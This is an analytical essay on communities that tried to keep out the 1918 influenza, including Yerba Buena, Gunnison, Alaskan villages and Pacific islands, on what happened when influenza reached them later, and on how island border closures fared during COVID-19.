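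But refuges rarely fail independently. The *Talune* carried influenza to Fiji, Western Samoa and Tonga on a single supply run, so it would have been a serious mistake to count them as three separate chances of escape.

A supplier's quarantine can also protect several places that depend on it. Australia's quarantine protected New Caledonia and, according to Short and colleagues, Pacific islands that relied on Australian supply ships. While it held, these islands were safer than their own precautions could have made them, but an early leak in Sydney could have exposed them all.

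One mistake, like a shared supplier, can expose several quarantined groups at once. Summers, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918*, describe a convoy quarantined at Freetown in August 1918 because of disease ashore. Captains and wireless operators from every ship nevertheless attended a conference aboard HMS *Mantua*, which had had an influenza outbreak on its way from Britain. That meeting exposed every ship to the same infection, however carefully each had kept its crew from going ashore. One of the ships, the *Tahiti*, sailed on 26 August with patients already in its hospital. Three days later its military commander estimated that 800 people were sick. More than 1,000 of the 1,217 aboard eventually caught influenza, and 77 died. Summers and colleagues cannot be sure that the conference was the source, because local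 workers had also resupplied the ship.

Shared failures can greatly reduce the chance that at least one refuge escapes. Suppose again that each of twenty refuges has a 10 percent chance of escape, but that there is a 30 percent chance of a shared failure that infects all of them. To keep each refuge's overall chance at 10 percent, its chance when there is no shared failure has to be about 14 percent. The chance that at least one escapes is then 67 percent instead of 88 percent, and adding more refuges with the same weakness could never raise it above 70 percent. If all twenty always escaped or failed together, the chance would be 10 percent, the same as for a single refuge.

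## Which other isolated communities escaped, and which did not?

Other places besides American Samoa kept influenza out in the autumn of 1918. In 2005 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency asked historians at the University of Michigan to look for communities in the continental United States that had done so. Officials wanted to know what had worked because the country might have to manage without a vaccine for a while in a new pandemic. Markel and colleagues summarised the results in a short article, and *A Historical Assessment of Nonpharmaceutical Disease Containment Strategies* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) gives the full history of each community.

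### The Michigan search

The researchers began with a 1927 survey of the pandemic by Edwin Jordan, which named several places that had supposedly escaped. They compared it with more than 350 federal, state and local reports, worked in 34 archives and libraries, and read over 1,400 newspaper and journal articles. A community qualified if it reported few cases and no more than one death from influenza or pneumonia while its precautions were in force, between September and December 1918.

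Several well-known escapes turned out to be false or impossible to check. Jordan counted Camp Custer, an army camp in Michigan, among the escapes, but its hospital had recorded 672 deaths from pneumonia in two months. Alfred Crosby wrote in his history of the pandemic that Darien and Milford, Connecticut, had no deaths, but the state's health reports show otherwise. There were almost no documents for Lake City, a tiny Colorado town also said to have escaped. Crosby is also McLane's source for Governor Poyer's October quarantine order, so that claim needs extra caution.

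The full report counts all seven remaining communities as having escaped, but the later article treats Bryn Mawr College separately because almost a quarter of its students caught influenza.

| Community | Population | Closed to outsiders | Influenza while closed | Influenza afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yerba Buena naval station, California | About 6,000 | 23 September to 21 November | None | 28 cases by the end of January, at least 5 deaths including pneumonia |
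| Gunnison, Colorado | 5,590 in the county, 1,329 of them in the town | 31 October to early February | None reported in the town; 2 cases and 1 death elsewhere in the county | At least 140 cases and 5 deaths in March |
| Princeton University, New Jersey | 1,142 students | Partly, 8 October to 21 December | 68 cases, no student deaths | Not recorded separately |
| Western Pennsylvania Institution for the Blind, Pittsburgh | 179 students | Early October to late November | None | 12 cases in December, no deaths |
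| Trudeau tuberculosis sanatorium, New York | About 150 patients | Always isolated | None | 27 cases and 1 death in February |
| Fletcher, Vermont | 737 | Never | 2 cases, no deaths | At least 2 cases in January |
| Bryn Mawr College, Pennsylvania | 465 students | Partly, about 1 October to 7 November | 110 cases, no deaths | Not recorded |

Markel and colleagues called these places "provisional" escape communities. The University of Michigan's *1918 Influenza Escape Communities* explains that the surviving evidence is not enough to show why they did so well. Their leaders' decisions may have protected them, or the virus may have missed them, as it missed some other places for no known reason. Low population density, geography and luck may also explain it. The case counts are uncertain because doctors had no laboratory test for influenza and diagnosed it from symptoms. The researchers thought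 the case for protective sequestration was strongest at Yerba Buena, and possibly at Gunnison.

### Yerba Buena

Yerba Buena is a 116-acre island in San Francisco Bay, about a mile from both San Francisco and Oakland. In 1918 the navy used it as a training station, and people could reach it only by boat. With 6,000 people it was as crowded as a large city, so low population density cannot explain why it escaped influenza.

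The navy's medical bureau had warned its stations about influenza in August but advised against quarantine as "impracticable". Rossiter, the island's commandant, closed the island anyway on 23 September. The next day, newspapers reported San Francisco's first case. Rossiter acted early, but he was probably also lucky, because an infected sailor could already have come back from shore leave. A later state report dated the start of the city's epidemic to the week before he closed the island.

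Nobody on the island could leave, and no visitors could land. Tugs still brought supplies, but their crews had to stay at least 20 feet from the sailors on the dock. Some new recruits still came from the mainland. Before the recruits boarded the ferry, staff sprayed their noses and throats with an antiseptic and made them put on gauze masks. They then spent several days in a quarantine camp, where they had to keep 20 feet apart. The distance probably helped more than the spray, because it made recruits less likely to infect each other while they waited.

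Staff also took temperatures, isolated anyone who seemed ill, hung muslin screens between bunks and heated the drinking fountains with a gas torch twice a day. The sailors put on circuses and a carnival to pass the time. Some popular histories describe sentries with orders to shoot anyone who landed without permission, but Markel and colleagues found no evidence for them.

The island had no influenza in the two months it was closed. It reopened on 21 November and had its first case on 6 December. Fewer than one in 1,000 people then died, partly because the worst of the epidemic around the bay was over.

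Mare Island, a navy yard about 35 miles away, received the same warnings from the navy, but its doctors judged a general quarantine "impracticable and valueless" and planned for extra medical staff instead. The yard later confined its enlisted men and kept new arrivals under observation for four days, but officers and shipyard workers came and went. Its epidemic began in earnest on 5 October. The yard's doctors asked the navy to stop sending recruits, but more kept arriving. The marines there had little influenza until new men came by train.

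The comparison supports Rossiter's decision, but the Mare Island yard could not have fully copied it. A training station could stop most of its traffic for two months and keep working, but the yard had warships to fit out, and its civilian workers lived in the nearby town of Vallejo.

### Gunnison

Gunnison was a mountain town on two railway lines and the centre of a county of mines and ranches. The county closed its schools on 8 October and other public places soon after. By 11 October there were 30 to 40 cases in Sargents, thirty miles from the town. On 31 October the county physician, F. P. Hanson, quarantined the whole county.

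Hanson had barricades with lanterns and warning signs put across the main highways near the county line. Drivers could cross the county if they did not stop. Anyone who got off a train had to spend two days in quarantine. Residents could leave freely but had to quarantine when they came back. The authorities jailed two motorists from Nebraska who drove around a barricade, and later fined a local man for evading quarantine.

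The system nearly collapsed on its first morning. Officials took a state senator and several other train passengers to a hall in the town, but had to release them within three hours because a county physician had no authority inside incorporated towns. The passengers agreed to quarantine at home. The next day local officials gave another doctor, J. W. Rockefeller, authority over the whole county.

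Two days was too short to detect many people who had caught influenza on the train, and officials lengthened the quarantine to five days in late November. In mid-December they made it illegal to sell train tickets to anywhere in the county except Gunnison town, so that all passengers would arrive where someone could meet them.

The county's two recorded cases were Ellen Gavette and her sister. Gavette met her sister, who was already ill, at the station, and they went to a remote ranch, where Gavette died on 4 November. There may have been other cases, since the local newspaper mentioned several mild or suspected ones, some of them in the town. On 15 November it also reported that nobody had died, although it had announced Gavette's death a week earlier. The town's record of no cases is therefore less certain than it looks, but a large outbreak would have been hard to miss.

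People in Gunnison grew tired of the restrictions. Officials planned to reopen the schools and churches around the end of November, but changed their minds after nearby towns relaxed their rules and had new outbreaks. Montrose, for example, reopened its schools on 2 December and had 26 new cases within five days. When Gunnison's officials decided to reopen the grammar schools in January, Rockefeller resigned in protest. The schools opened on 20 January with voluntary attendance.

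The summary tables give 20 January as the end of the closure, but the detailed history shows that officials kept quarantining travellers until the first week of February. The closure therefore lasted about three months, or almost four counting from when the schools closed. Influenza reached the county in mid-March. Most cases were mild, though at least five young people died of pneumonia. Officials did not close the county again.

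Influenza reached Gunnison's neighbours, so the town did not escape simply because it was remote. Silverton, a mining town high in the same part of Colorado, had more than 100 cases and 31 deaths by early October. Other towns in the region also tried quarantine and isolation, but none of those with usable records escaped. Markel and colleagues believe Montrose used many of the same measures as Gunnison but carried them out less well. They may be right, but it is easy to conclude that a quarantine was badly run once it has failed. Gunnison's own newspaper was among the critics of Montrose's quarantine.

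### The weaker cases

Fletcher, a farming town in Vermont, did not close itself off. Its schools and churches shut under a statewide order, but the rest of Vermont still had more than 43,000 reported cases. Influenza killed about 0.5 percent of the state's people in 1918, so a town of Fletcher's size could expect about four deaths. If deaths had been distributed at random, about one such town in forty would have had none. Deaths actually came in clusters, which makes a town with no deaths even less surprising.

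Princeton did not keep influenza out. Most of its students were in military training, and new trainees kept arriving from infected camps. Students could not leave the campus without a pass, but there is no record of similar limits on the faculty, and a few parents visited. The student soldiers had 68 cases and no deaths, which Markel and colleagues compare with two deaths in 136 cases at Harvard and at least five in 325 at Dartmouth. About 1.5 percent of patients at those two colleges died. At that rate, 68 cases would produce no deaths more than a third of the time, and even the 110 cases at Bryn Mawr would produce none about one time in five.

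The Trudeau sanatorium stood about three miles from the small town of Saranac Lake, in the Adirondack Mountains. Such hospitals strictly controlled who came and went, even in normal times. Its doctors vaccinated most of the patients, but against a bacterium that does not cause influenza. No record survives of any other special precautions. A survey in mid-December found only seven cases in the town, so the sanatorium may have escaped in the autumn because there was little influenza nearby.

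The school for the blind probably deserves more weight than Markel and colleagues give it. They describe it as already cut off from society, as institutions for disabled people were at the time. But it stood in a busy district of Pittsburgh, where about 4,500 people died, and its students normally went home at weekends. The school stopped those visits, barred outsiders and had no cases. It then let the students go home for Thanksgiving, and 12 returned with influenza. So the students had not been immune, and the virus was still nearby when they went home. One small school is weak evidence, but Yerba Buena followed the same pattern, with no cases while it was closed and its first about two weeks after it reopened.

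### Alaska's guarded settlements

Alaska was a US territory of about 55,000 people in 1920, many of them in places that were hard to reach in winter. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* compares 14 places that took precautions. Eight of them reported no deaths in the first wave, and the largest of these was Fairbanks, with about 3,500 people.

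The eight settlements set up quarantine stations on the trails leading to them and posted armed guards. Nenana's residents had to wear a coloured badge on their hats, red for people free of influenza, and faced fines or jail if they did not. Fairbanks examined its residents from time to time and gave the healthy ones a band to wear.

The dates show that the guards were not the only protection. Skagway, Unalakleet, Nenana and Fairbanks began their restrictions between 2 and 11 November. Copper Center and Kennecott did not start until the second half of December, and Akiak and Marshall waited until January, when the first wave was nearly over. Something else had kept deaths away from those last four until then. One possible reason given in the study is that travel was difficult that autumn because there was too little snow for sleds. The four early closures are therefore better evidence that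 the guards helped, since influenza was spreading through Alaska for most of the time they were in force.

Some Alaska Native villages closed themselves off voluntarily, and White Mountain, Elim and Chignik escaped this way. Farther inland, people at Chena turned back travellers from lower down the Tanana River. At Mary's Igloo, visitors from Teller had already infected the lower part of the settlement when teachers set up a quarantine to protect the upper part.

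Alaska's ports had less success with a weaker method. In October the territorial governor ordered doctors to meet every ship and act if they found influenza aboard. In practice this was often partial quarantine. At Cape Nome, the last steamer of the season, the *Victoria*, arrived on 20 October. The health officer held the passengers until 23 October and released them because none had symptoms. Deaths began after 3 November, which is about when someone infected by a newly released passenger would have died. In all, 334 people died, or 8.5 percent of the district's population. (One table in the study dates the quarantine to November, but that would put it after the first deaths.)

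Douglas, a ferry trip from Juneau, shows how hard it can be to tell when a barrier failed. It had no deaths between 30 October and early December, then reported the first on 9 December. The study attributes the outbreak there to the lifting of the restrictions, but they were still in force that day, which was their last. Victims of the 1918 influenza usually died a week or more after falling ill, so the virus had probably entered Douglas before the restrictions ended.

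### When remoteness failed

Infection from a single supply ship could destroy a settlement on the coast of Labrador, in north-eastern Canada. The Independent's *NL’s Last Great Pandemic* describes how the *Sagona* anchored at Cartwright on 20 October 1918 with four infected crewmen. Influenza killed 69 of the 300 people around Sandwich Bay, a slightly higher share than in Western Samoa.

Meanwhile, the *Harmony*, a Moravian mission ship, was making its last delivery before winter to Okak and Hebron, two Inuit villages farther north. The villagers helped unload the cargo, and within days hundreds of people had symptoms. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1918 Spanish Flu* reports that 204 of Okak's 263 residents (78 percent) died. Budgell's *We All Expected to Die* gives a death rate of 71 percent for the two villages together. Both rates are more than three times Western Samoa's.

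Budgell told the Independent that so many people fell ill at once that "nobody could take care of anybody else". The same thing happened in Samoan villages, but Okak also faced a northern winter. Its survivors moved by dog sled to Hopedale and Nain, according to Nunatsiaq News' *The Labrador pandemic of 1918*, and nobody stayed in the village.

Few ships called at these villages, which should have improved their chances. But the villagers depended on the ship that did call, and unloading it brought many of them into contact with the crew. Remoteness reduces the number of arrivals but can make each one more dangerous. The villagers might have avoided infection if the crew had left the cargo on the shore and sailed before anyone came to collect it. Yerba Buena accepted supplies throughout its closure by keeping the people who delivered them apart from the people on the island. To do the same,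 Okak would have needed a warning before the ship arrived.

Remote places also suffered more once influenza got in. Average death rates in Alaska's regions ranged from about 1 to 38 percent, and some communities lost more than 90 percent of their people. Van Doren, Steele and colleagues (2025) report in *Body Size and Risk of Death During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* that Alaska Natives were only about half the territory's population but accounted for 83 percent of its recorded deaths from 1918 to 1920. They suggest that poor food supplies, other diseases and the effects of colonial rule had left many people in worse health before the pandemic. OsloMet's *New research sheds light on mortality rate disparities in Alaska* describes remoteness itself as a risk factor, a hypothesis that researchers Svenn-Erik Mamelund and Lisa Sattenspiel drew from pandemic records.

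Distance could delay the virus. *The 1919–21 influenza pandemic in Greenland* (Ingholt, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) dates the pandemic there to the years after the autumn 1918 wave. But a settlement that relies on distance alone has no defence once a ship brings the infection.

### What the successes shared

Every community that convincingly escaped had advance warning. Gunnison and Yerba Buena could follow influenza's spread across the country, while towns on the East Coast often had cases before they knew what was coming. Alaska's government heard about the danger in late September, before the disease arrived. Warning was not enough by itself, since Mare Island and Cape Nome were also warned but did not escape.

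The successful places also had few entrances and controlled them. Guards could watch a dock, a railway station or a mountain trail, but not every street into Pittsburgh. The school for the blind in the middle of that city managed to isolate itself because it only had to control its own doors.

Markel and colleagues think neither Gunnison nor Yerba Buena could have escaped without the full cooperation of the people inside. In Gunnison that cooperation was partly voluntary and had begun to weaken after eleven weeks. The sailors on Yerba Buena were under orders, so we can't infer much from their obedience about how long civilians would accept such rules. Besides entertaining people, the carnival was probably a sensible precaution, because bored people have more reason to slip out.

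Having their own food helped some communities. The school for the blind had installed a cold-storage plant that summer, and many of Gunnison's people lived on ranches and could largely feed themselves. Markel and colleagues list self-sufficiency among the conditions for success, but Yerba Buena depended on regular deliveries by tug. A closed community needs either a large store of food or a way to receive goods without meeting the people who bring them.

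### The missing failures

These lessons come mostly from places that escaped influenza. Suppose 200 towns closed their roads in 1918, that this made no difference, and that each had a 3 percent chance of escaping by luck. About six would escape. A researcher looking for escapes would find six towns with strict quarantines, each with a doctor or mayor who believed the quarantine had worked. To measure the effect of quarantine, the researcher would also need to know how many closed towns caught influenza and how many open ones did not.

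Markel and colleagues recognised this problem. They examined several army camps and groups of ships that had tried many of the same measures with less success, but left them out of the case studies and recommended studying such places later. The Alaskan study is more informative because it includes failures as well as successes. But it covers only places with good records of their precautions, so it cannot show how often similar settlements escaped without taking precautions.

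A community can also appear to have escaped because its cases weren't recorded. McLeod and colleagues found no reports of influenza from Fiji's Lau and Yasawa islands, but a few mild cases on a small island without a doctor might have gone unreported. Fletcher is better documented because Vermont required doctors to report influenza and published the results.

The University of Michigan historians later studied 43 American cities, rather than only communities that had succeeded. Cities that acted early, combined several measures and kept them in place had lower death rates. This is better evidence about how to limit an epidemic, but we can learn little from it about how to keep one out, because none of the known escape communities was a large city.

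## What happened when influenza later reached the places that had escaped?

Influenza eventually reached Pacific islands that had avoided it in 1918. It killed about 1 person in 1,000 in American Samoa and New Caledonia, but 86 in 1,000 on Jaluit, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Shanks and Brundage used published accounts, mission records and death registers to trace what later happened on islands with no reported influenza epidemic in 1918 and 1919, and found figures for six of them.

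| Place | Epidemic | Share of people ill | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yule Island, off Papua | 1920 and later | No figure | Up to 68 a year from all causes, compared with a usual 30 |
| New Caledonia | 1921 | 80% of local people, 42% of Europeans | 1 |
| American Samoa | 1926 | At least 25% | 1 |
| Rotuma, north of Fiji | 1927–28 | No figure | 38 |
| Jaluit, Marshall Islands | 1931 | No figure | 86 |
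| Niue, east of Tonga | 1944 | Roughly 70% | 40 |

### Mild epidemics in American Samoa and New Caledonia

While Australia was restricting shipping to New Caledonia, the only influenza cases there were among people isolated at the port. The epidemic of July 1921 made most of the local population ill but killed only 34 of about 33,000 people. Four of the dead were Europeans. The low death rate was therefore not due to people avoiding infection. At most about one patient in 400 died, compared with one in 18 (129 of 2,351) on Niue in 1944.

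Sources disagree about when influenza returned to American Samoa. McLeod and colleagues give 1920, citing Alfred Crosby's history, but Shanks and Brundage give 1926, when it killed about 1 person in 1,000, or roughly eight or nine people. Both dates could be right if a small outbreak in 1920 came before the first large epidemic. But if the 1920 infection spread widely, many people already had some immunity by 1926, and American Samoa is a poor example of how influenza affects a population after many years without it.

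Western Samoa had the same epidemic in 1926. In the Poverty Bay Herald's *'Flu in Samoa* (1926), a correspondent at Apia wrote that American Samoa had caught it first and "rather badly". Attacks usually lasted 48 hours, and most patients could work again on the fourth day. No deaths had been reported when the correspondent wrote. Western Samoa eventually recorded 25, mostly among old people, or fewer than 1 per 1,000 people. Many adults in Western Samoa had survived the 1918 virus, while American Samoans had not been exposed to it, at least before 1920. The two populations still came through the 1926 epidemic about equally well, so missing the pandemic does not seem to have left American Samoa unusually vulnerable.

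### Deadly epidemics on remote islands

Measles had killed about 16 percent of Rotuma's people in 1911, so officials there had good reason to fear new infections. They stopped all shipping from November 1918 to February 1919, and the island escaped the pandemic. But pneumonia and influenza killed 3.8 percent of the population in 1927–28 and 1.9 percent in 1947–48.

Niue was about 3,000 km from its administrators in New Zealand, and few ships called there. Shanks and Brundage write that contact with outsiders increased sharply during the Second World War, when the island got an airfield. Influenza epidemics followed in 1942 and 1944, and the second killed about 4 percent of the population.

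Jaluit lost about 10 percent of its people to influenza in 1910. It apparently escaped the 1918 pandemic, then lost 140 people in 1931.

### Was it a milder virus?

One possible reason for the mild epidemics is that the virus had weakened by the time it arrived. Tasmania's late, mild epidemic in 1919 fits this idea. If the virus had simply become less dangerous everywhere, the islands infected last should have had the lowest death rates, but Jaluit in 1931 and Niue in 1944 both had much higher rates than New Caledonia in 1921.

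Shanks and Brundage suggest that different influenza viruses caused Western Samoa's epidemic in 1918 and American Samoa's in 1926. They cite genetic research suggesting that three lines of the H1N1 type, to which the 1918 virus belongs, were already circulating before the pandemic. Samoans in both colonies had probably been exposed to much the same diseases before 1918, so if a lack of earlier infections had been enough to kill a fifth of Western Samoa's people, American Samoans should have been in similar danger in 1926. Their death rate was about 200 times lower. The 1926 virus was almost certainly less dangerous, but it could have been a weakened descendant of the 1918 virus rather than a separate one.

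A different virus is a less convincing explanation for New Caledonia's low death rate. Shanks, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The unusually diverse mortality patterns in the Pacific region*, concluded that a single strain probably affected all the islands during the pandemic. They extend the pandemic to July 1921 to include New Caledonia's epidemic. If they are right, closely related viruses killed about a fifth of the people in one colony and a thousandth of those in New Caledonia less than three years later. The strain may have weakened in the meantime, but the people of New Caledonia may also have been better able to survive it.

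Better care could explain some of the difference, since care had broken down in Western Samoa in 1918. New Caledonia's low death rate shows that an epidemic can reach most of a population without killing many people, perhaps because patients recovered quickly enough to look after each other. In Western Samoa in 1926, village women's committees, formed in 1924 for child welfare work, also nursed the sick. Nursing probably saved some lives, but it is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference by itself, especially since most patients were back at work within days.

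### Did isolation make people more vulnerable?

Shanks and Brundage describe American Samoa and New Caledonia as established colonial outposts, and the other four islands as extremely isolated. They think people on the isolated islands died at higher rates because they had been exposed to fewer kinds of respiratory infection, which left their immune systems less able to deal with a new one.

Shanks, Hussell and Brundage (2012), in *Epidemiological isolation causing variable mortality in Island populations*, compared islands that had influenza during the pandemic. Death rates ranged from 0.4 percent in Hawaii to 22 percent in Western Samoa. They concluded that people who had met a variety of respiratory infections before 1918 were less likely to die. Being on an island was not dangerous in itself, since *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic* lists Jamaica,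 Barbados and the Bahamas among the places with low death rates.

Death rates also varied within a single island. On Saipan, influenza killed 12 percent of the Chamorros and 0.4 percent of the Caroline Islanders, though both groups probably caught the same virus. Shanks and colleagues suggest that the two groups had different histories of infection. The death rates alone cannot confirm this, because the groups may also have differed in wealth, housing or genes.

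Only 0.13 percent of soldiers from French Polynesia who had completed their initial training died of influenza, while the colony as a whole lost 16 percent of its people. Army life would have exposed these soldiers to many infections, which may have protected them, but they were also fit and had army doctors. The figure also leaves out recruits who died before finishing their training, and recruits were at particular risk. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* reports that American soldiers with less than four months' service accounted for 20,837 of 34,446 deaths from influenza and pneumonia.

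Shanks and Brundage (2012), in *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, propose a way in which earlier infections could have affected survival:

1. T cells, a kind of immune cell, can recognise proteins inside an influenza virus. These vary less between strains than the proteins on its surface.
2. Someone who had met only one related strain might have had many T cells directed at the same small piece of protein. When the 1918 virus arrived with that piece, the T cells overreacted and damaged the airways.
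3. For a short time afterwards, bacteria could invade the lungs more easily. A patient who met unfamiliar bacteria during that time had no antibodies against them and could develop fatal pneumonia.

People with many past infections would have had a wider range of T cells and antibodies, which would have made them safer at both stages. This could explain why ships' crews and army nurses caught influenza about as often as others but died less often. It could also explain why Australian soldiers who had been ill in the spring of 1918 were just as likely to catch influenza in the autumn but much less likely to die. A study in pigs gives some support: pigs vaccinated against one swine influenza strain developed worse pneumonia when researchers infected them with a very different strain. But a vaccinated pig is not a close match for a person who has recovered from influenza, and nobody can test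 the T cells of people who died in 1918.

The deaths of children on remote islands are also hard to explain with this theory. It predicts that people catching influenza for the first time should often control the virus without overreacting, because their T cells have no earlier infection to remember. Yet Shanks and Brundage found that both children and adults died at high rates in the later epidemics on isolated islands, and the 1918 epidemic in Western Samoa killed more than a tenth of the children there. Something besides an overreaction to a second infection must have contributed to these deaths.

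The deaths on Jaluit are also hard to explain if one earlier epidemic is enough to protect people. Adults over 21 who had grown up there had lived through the 1910 epidemic, but the death rate in 1931 was almost as high. Yule Island had deadly influenza years in 1920, 1931–32 and 1940–42. Shanks and Brundage suggest that people may need several different infections before they respond well to a new virus. That would explain the deaths on both islands, but so would poor nutrition or a lack of medical care in every epidemic.

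### Isolation or genes?

Some researchers have attributed the high death rates to genetic differences between islanders and other populations. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, tested whether natural selection could explain why the first epidemics after European contact were much deadlier than later ones. They simulated an island of 1,000 people, introduced three infections, and reintroduced them 15 years later. They looked for conditions under which an early epidemic killed at least 20 percent of the population within three months, but no epidemic after the reintroduction killed more than 5 percent that quickly.

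Natural selection could contribute to this pattern only if particular protective genes were already common on many separate islands before the infections arrived. The pattern appeared much more easily if infections killed a smaller share of patients as more of the population became immune. This could happen because most new patients would then be children, who survive some diseases better than adults. With fewer people sick at once, each person might also be exposed to less of the virus.

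The model shows that isolation could explain the pattern without genetic change, but not that it did. It also assumes that one infection gives lifelong immunity, which is wrong for influenza. This may be why the model does not fit Jaluit, where death rates were about 10 percent in 1910 and 8.6 percent in 1931. Tarantola and colleagues still think genes contributed to the differences across the Pacific.

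Later epidemics suggest that isolation is not the whole explanation. *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region* reports that Indigenous people in Pacific countries are two to five times overrepresented among severe influenza cases in modern epidemics, including New Caledonia's in 2009. These populations have regular contact with the rest of the world, so poverty, other illnesses or genes may be responsible. The 1918 gap also appeared outside the Pacific. *Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century* (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that Indigenous people died at 4.8 times the European rate in Fiji, and that the ratio was the same for the Sami in Norway. Remoteness or poverty might explain the Norwegian figure, but Pacific genes cannot.

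### Six islands and no laboratory tests

Without laboratory tests, doctors may have blamed influenza for some deaths that had other causes, and Rotuma's figures combine influenza with pneumonia. Shanks and Brundage acknowledge that some islands they counted as having escaped may have had unrecorded cases in 1918. They also list a 1921 epidemic on Niue with a question mark. If it happened, Niue had gone without influenza for less time than it appears.

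The comparison of later epidemics also covers only six islands. If isolation had no effect on death rates, the two least isolated islands would still have the two lowest rates by chance one time in fifteen. Mild epidemics are less likely than deadly ones to appear in a remote atoll's records, so the survey may make isolated islands look more vulnerable than they were. The Solomon Islands and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands probably escaped in 1918 too, but the comparison leaves them out.

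### Excluding an infection or delaying it

A quarantine excludes an epidemic if it keeps the infection out until the epidemic is over everywhere else, and only delays it if the same infection gets in later. American Samoa seems to have excluded the deadly epidemic of 1918, although it could not keep influenza out forever. If the virus that reached New Caledonia in 1921 was the pandemic strain, the quarantine there only delayed the epidemic, but for long enough that it killed very few people.

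Delay reduces the death rate only if something improves before the infection arrives. Penman and colleagues note that deadly influenza struck islands the pandemic had missed, even when the viruses involved were not especially lethal in other countries. This happened on Niue after a delay of more than two decades.

Even so, the later epidemics probably did not kill more people on the remote islands than the 1918 pandemic would have. Rotuma's death rate of 3.8 percent in 1927–28 was below Fiji's 5.2 percent in 1918. Niue's 4 percent was at the bottom of the range for Tonga, and Jaluit's 8.6 percent was about half of Nauru's 16 percent. These are rough comparisons between different islands, and Rotuma had another serious epidemic in 1947–48. But many people who died in the later epidemics had lived years longer because of the delay.

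Isolation prevents infections but may also prevent people from building up the immunity that would help them survive later ones. The length of the isolation probably matters a great deal. American Samoa's quarantine lasted three years at most, and adults there kept whatever immunity they had from the influenza of 1901 and 1913. Only young children had never been exposed to it. On the remote islands, by contrast, ships had been rare for generations. A community that closes for a pandemic and then reopens is therefore in much less danger than one that stays closed for decades.

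Influenza eventually became less deadly on Niue. Five epidemics between 1976 and 1983 each made more than 30 percent of the population ill but killed very few people, with only two deaths in 1983. Regular contact with ordinary influenza may have given the islanders more immunity. Antibiotics may also have saved many patients who developed bacterial pneumonia.

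## Could islands still serve as refuges from a pandemic today?

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, the governments of Samoa and American Samoa tried to keep it out. Both succeeded for about two years, which gave them time to vaccinate people before the virus spread on the islands.

### COVID-19 in the two Samoas

Samoa, formerly Western Samoa, had just had a measles epidemic that killed 83 people, and its government acted early. In February 2020 it refused entry to eight of its own citizens, who were flying home from India through Singapore, and sent them back to Fiji. It banned cruise ships later that month, and on 20 March it closed the border to everyone except returning citizens. Cargo ships could still bring goods and petrol.

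American Samoa announced restrictions on 6 March, cutting the number of flights and requiring travellers from Hawaii to spend 14 days there and get a health clearance. The governor, Lolo Matalasi Moliga, declared a public health emergency on 18 March, and a further order in June barred cargo and fishing crews from coming ashore.

Samoa News' *American Samoa has succeeded in fighting covid-19 while U.S. govt failed*, a reprint of Droessler's article, reports that Moliga asked historical experts in March for information about the 1918 influenza. Later that month the territory's Historic Preservation Office sent him documents including Governor Poyer's quarantine order. Droessler thinks the memory of 1918 explains much of the territory's success. It may have helped people accept the restrictions, but the first of them were probably in force before the documents arrived. American Samoa was also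 still under a state of emergency because of measles in neighboring Samoa, which closed its own border just as firmly despite having no successful quarantine to remember.

Infected people still reached both Samoa and American Samoa. In November 2020, three crew members of the container ship *Fesco Askold* tested positive at Pago Pago, days after the ship had docked at Apia. Nine days later, port officials, the health department and the ship's owners agreed that local dock workers could handle its containers. No outbreak followed in either place.

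Samoa narrowly avoided an outbreak in January 2022. Ten passengers on a flight from Brisbane tested positive in quarantine, more cases followed, and five of the nurses looking after them caught the virus. The government locked down the whole country for a week and found no spread outside the quarantine facility, although a nurse and a driver had broken the rules by leaving it to visit a cash machine. Samoa found its first case in the community on 17 March 2022, nearly two years after it closed its border. Five weeks later it had counted 6,731 cases.

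By the end of January 2022, American Samoa had found 18 infected arrivals and no local cases, but the virus spread there too that year. The territory recorded 34 deaths among about 50,000 people, and Samoa recorded 31 among about 200,000. That is roughly 0.7 deaths per 1,000 people in American Samoa and 0.15 in Samoa, compared with about 200 in Western Samoa in 1918. American Samoa had the higher death rate this time, by a margin too large to be chance, but the two health services may have differed in how thoroughly they tested people and recorded deaths.

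COVID-19 was far less deadly than the 1918 influenza was in Western Samoa, so most of that improvement was not due to border controls. But delaying the virus's arrival was more useful in 2020 than in 1918, because other countries were developing a vaccine while the islands waited.

### Did islands do better than other countries?

The broadest recent comparison, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025), covers 193 sovereign states, 48 of them islands. It uses excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years, adjusted for the ages of the population. This measure does not depend on how many COVID-19 cases each country diagnosed. Over 2020 and 2021 together, islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 in other countries. Each state counts equally in these averages,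 so a tiny island state counts as much as Indonesia.

Boyd and colleagues also counted the days each country spent at the strictest level of border control, a ban on arrivals from all regions or a total closure. Among the islands that reached this level, longer closures tended to go with fewer excess deaths, with a correlation of −0.62. Among non-island countries the correlation was only −0.13, perhaps because closing airports does little good when people from neighbouring countries can walk or drive in.

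But the correlation leaves out the countries that never closed completely, and those countries did surprisingly well. The table gives average excess deaths per 100,000 people, with the number of countries in brackets.

| | Never fully closed | Shorter closure | Longer closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 27.5 (9) | 102.8 (20) | 42.3 (19) |
| Other countries | 98.0 (24) | 203.9 (60) | 220.6 (60) |

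Some of the islands that stayed open quarantined travellers. Barbados required 14 days, and Antigua and Barbuda used approved hotels. Both had fewer deaths than expected in 2020–21. Pago Pago also relied on quarantine in 1918 and never banned all ships. A government that quarantines every arrival properly may not need to turn most of them away.

Closure seems to have mattered most for poor islands. In the poorest third of countries, the seven islands with longer closures averaged 12.2 excess deaths per 100,000, and the eight with shorter closures averaged 152.6. In the richest third, islands with longer and shorter closures had almost the same rate. The governments of Vanuatu and the Cook Islands decided that they had to keep COVID-19 out because their hospitals could not cope with it.

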